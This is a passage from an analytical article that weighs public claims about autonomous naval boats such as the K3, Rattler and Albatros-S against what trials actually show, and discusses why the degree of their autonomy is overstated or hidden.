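| Albatros-S can continue without communications | Group movement, and a hit on a ship that people had chosen | Group movement holds up, finishing an attack alone is unproven |
| Rattler is "autonomous" | Five boats with a pilot each | Misleading as a description of the 2025 trial |
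| K3 boats will "sense, track, identify, and defeat" threats | Cameras, a radar prototype and remote piloting | Sensing holds up, no public sign of weapons or of a Hormuz deployment |
| Type 91 will carry missiles without a crew | A plan and a request to industry | Too early to judge |

The best-supported claims are about movement. Singapore's account of how its MARSEC patrol boats avoid collisions has gaps, but it is stronger than any of the six claims because the defence ministry names one task and gives figures for it. The ministry does not claim that the boats fire by themselves.

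### Why the claims run ahead

In its May announcement, the British government used "autonomous" for minehunting equipment, the Krakens, and the systems that Lyme Bay would carry. As long as the word covers such different jobs, a company that described its products more narrowly would look worse than a competitor that did not.

Buyers also have reasons to use the word "autonomous" broadly. Ballard says a frigate with K3s can take "its own task group with it". That is cheap only if a few people can look after many boats, so the case for buying them depends partly on future software. Descriptions of the current boat can easily include savings that are only expected. Ministers face more pressure because they have cancelled a crewed destroyer in favour of a fleet that relies on uncrewed ships, and they would find it awkward to keep calling those ships unproven.

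People also describe planned capabilities as if they already existed. Ballard told UK Defence Journal that he could "now" deploy K3s from Type 26 and Type 31 frigates, although the launch equipment was in final trials and Britain was still building both classes. He does not seem to have been trying to mislead anyone, since in the same interview he was frank about poor communications and how much he did not know. But anyone who quoted that sentence alone would have reported a capability the navy did not yet have.

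### When public accounts understate autonomy

A boat may also be able to do more than its owner has shown. Navies hide capabilities from enemies, and a government that has promised not to build "fully autonomous" weapons has a political reason to say little about software that comes close to full autonomy.

A gun on a K3 would show up in photographs of Portsmouth Harbour, and live firing needs a range and safety warnings and usually gets some publicity. Software that recognises boats or finishes an approach without a data link is not visible from outside. The lack of any picture of an armed British K3 is therefore fairly good evidence that the navy had not routinely armed them, but the lack of any announcement about target-recognition software is much weaker evidence that the boats have none.

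Frequent updates make it harder to compare claims with practice. Ballard expects to add new capabilities to boats like the K3 every six to nine months, compared with years for a destroyer. A description written when the navy ordered the boats in March could be one version out of date by December. An update would not change how the hull looks, and the boats already carry processors for AI models. Dee also reports that K3s have appeared in Ukraine, where a wartime user would have strong reasons to add functions quickly and keep them secret.

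The same caution applies to Aselsan and Elbit. Either company may have run jamming tests for a customer and kept the results secret, so its claims about working without communications could be true. Buyers can ask to see any such results, but everyone else has to treat the claims as unproven.

Staffing may be a better guide than brochures to how autonomous the boats are. If the British squadron begins to run ten boats in traffic with three or four people at the controls, software must be doing most of the steering and lookout. Staffing would not show who decides to fire, however. To determine that, outsiders would need to know what the operator has to approve and what the weapon does if approval never arrives.
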